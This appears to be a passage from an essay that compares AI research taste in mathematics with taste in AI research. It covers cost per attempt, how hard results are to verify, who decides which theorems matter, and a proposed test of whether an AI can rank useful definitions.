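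Mathematicians disagree about how much taste machines have. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, writes that AI is already producing "beautiful new ideas". Steven Strogatz, who co-hosted the panel, said colleagues tell him privately that people are still better at knowing what is interesting, but he predicted that this advantage would not last long. Vakil was more doubtful. He thought AI can improve at anything that comes with enough examples, but that researchers also have to face situations unlike any they have seen. He found some AI proofs "fantastically interesting and beautiful", but not most of them. Venkatesh saw no reason why a machine couldn't produce something he found interesting.

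In September, Litt wrote that AI was arguably still worse than people at building theories and asking questions, but that mathematicians would be unwise to rely on that. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch also expect that people will still have to formulate and prioritise questions, but accept that AI may eventually do this better.

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay from August, divides AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It counts choosing the right direction as a form of creativity, but finds no case in which AI had built a substantial new theory. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later, and it is hard to tell whether it contains such a theory. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".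 If there is a new theory in the proof's 17 million lines of Lean, other mathematicians cannot build on it until someone finds it.

### Deciding what matters

Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that however capable AI becomes, it cannot take over the part of taste that involves deciding what matters to people. All theorems are equally true, and most have no direct practical use, so their significance "comes from the value we assign to them". AI can help to propose and evaluate questions, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*". Braverman therefore sees nothing dishonest in mathematicians changing what they reward now that proofs are easier to produce, just as nobody would object to appraisers marking down the price of gold if someone invented alchemy.

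Venkatesh quotes the mathematician Edward Huntington making a similar point in the 1930s. Once someone asks a question within a system of axioms, the axioms determine the answer, but nothing in them requires anyone to ask. Huntington said the question comes from "the realm of human volition".

Braverman's argument is more about an AI system's authority to decide which theorems matter than about its ability to do so. Even if a system could perfectly predict which theorems mathematicians would value after ten years of discussion, mathematicians could still refuse to let it decide for them. A laboratory could nevertheless use its predictions to choose problems.

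AI research differs from mathematics because laboratories can measure whether a model is better. A new training method that reaches the same prediction error with half the compute is an improvement even if every researcher finds it dull. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding, but a training method can save compute even if nobody understands it. For self-improvement, the main test is whether the new model makes the next round of research easier, which does not depend on what anyone finds interesting.

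Even if Braverman is right about mathematics, AI systems could still improve themselves without people's sense of what is interesting. His argument also weakens the case that success in mathematics carries over to AI research, because the more mathematical taste depends on what mathematicians decide to value, the less a system can learn from it about training models.

AI research still requires human choices, though. Suppose a change makes a model 10% better at coding but also makes it flatter its users more. Researchers can measure both effects, but someone has to decide whether the coding gain justifies the added flattery. A loop aimed only at speeding up AI research would require fewer such decisions, but people would still have chosen that aim.

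### Where the two fields differ

| | Mathematics | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback time | Often hours to find a proof, but years to learn whether it matters | Minutes for a very small model, weeks or months for a large one |
| Cost per attempt | Tens to hundreds of dollars for some research problems | About $100 in chip time for 40 hours on one H100, or $1.8 million for a thousand chips for a month |
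| Clarity of success | A computer can check a formal proof | A score can be noisy, and a gain may vanish in a larger model |
| Source of problems | Thousands of questions that people have already published | A few lasting goals, and many smaller questions that researchers choose as they go |

The mathematical costs come from First Proof, an independent test that Tao describes. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online. For seven of the ten, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable proof. Etingof and Gerovitch write that AI can now find a decent result within an hour, but they warn that reports of successes leave out the failed attempts. The AI research costs are based on Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 per hour for one chip.

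Cost matters most when most attempts fail. At $100 an attempt, Kontorovich's 1,000 problems would cost $100,000, or $10,000 for each of the ten successes. A thousand month-long runs, each on a thousand chips, would cost $1.8 billion, or $180 million per success at the same success rate. A laboratory can therefore try every problem on a mathematical list but has to choose among large experiments. This is the scarce-compute argument for taste, and AI's results in mathematics do not refute it. They are more relevant to research on small models, where an attempt costs about as much as one in mathematics.

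Checking a proof is not always easy or conclusive either. Mathematicians still have to read informal proofs. Tao notes that a website of Erdős's problems already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that a substantial number of them have no expert willing to vouch for them yet. A computer can check a formal proof, but the formal statement may not match the intended one. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. If the formal version accidentally allows zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ disproves it, and the checker will accept the disproof.

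AI research has an advantage too, because experiments can correct poor research taste. Woit quotes John von Neumann's 1947 warning that mathematics far from its empirical sources could become "a disorganized mass of details and complexities" unless people with very good taste guided it. A mathematician can spend decades on a theory that turns out to matter to nobody, whereas a laboratory pursuing an unproductive idea will eventually see that its models are not improving. It may have used a great deal of compute by then.

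The two fields also provide different material for learning taste. Tao points out that AI's success in mathematics depends on theories that people refined over centuries by restating results in their natural generality and connecting them to other results. AI research is much younger, and its methods change quickly. But Klowden and Tao note that mathematicians mostly publish the proofs that worked and say little about the attempts that led to them. An AI laboratory can record every experiment it runs, including failures, so it may have better material for teaching a model which ideas to avoid.

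Success in mathematics is decent evidence that AI can choose a good approach to a fixed problem when each attempt takes few resources. We can't infer much from it about how AI would allocate scarce chips among large experiments or choose goals without being given a list.

### An idea that others build on

The mathematical achievement most relevant to AI research would be a new concept or question that an AI proposed unprompted and that others then used to solve different problems. The definitions Bessis invented are a human example. The unit distance result comes close because people reused its techniques, but Erdős had posed the question.

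The AI system would also have to recognise which of its ideas were promising. If it published 10,000 definitions and mathematicians found one useful, the mathematicians would have supplied most of the taste. If it picked out five in advance and three became widely used, that would be strong evidence that it could select problems. The transformer is comparable to a widely used definition, since AI laboratories have built on it for years. An AI system that could recognise such ideas early would be far more useful than one that could only answer questions from a list.

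Mathematicians might take years to adopt a concept, but other AI agents could test it in days. Researchers could collect 400 open problems from several fields and give one group of agents the five definitions that the system ranked highest. A second group would get five definitions that the system had rejected, and a third would get none. All three groups would have the same model and budget, and the problems would exclude any that the system had used to develop its definitions.

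Suppose the agents with the top-ranked definitions solved 40 problems and each of the other two groups solved 20. The system would have found ideas that doubled other agents' output and correctly ranked them above those it rejected, without people giving it a list of problems. If all three groups solved about 20, the definitions might still be useful to mathematicians, but they would not be evidence that the system could choose ideas that speed up research.
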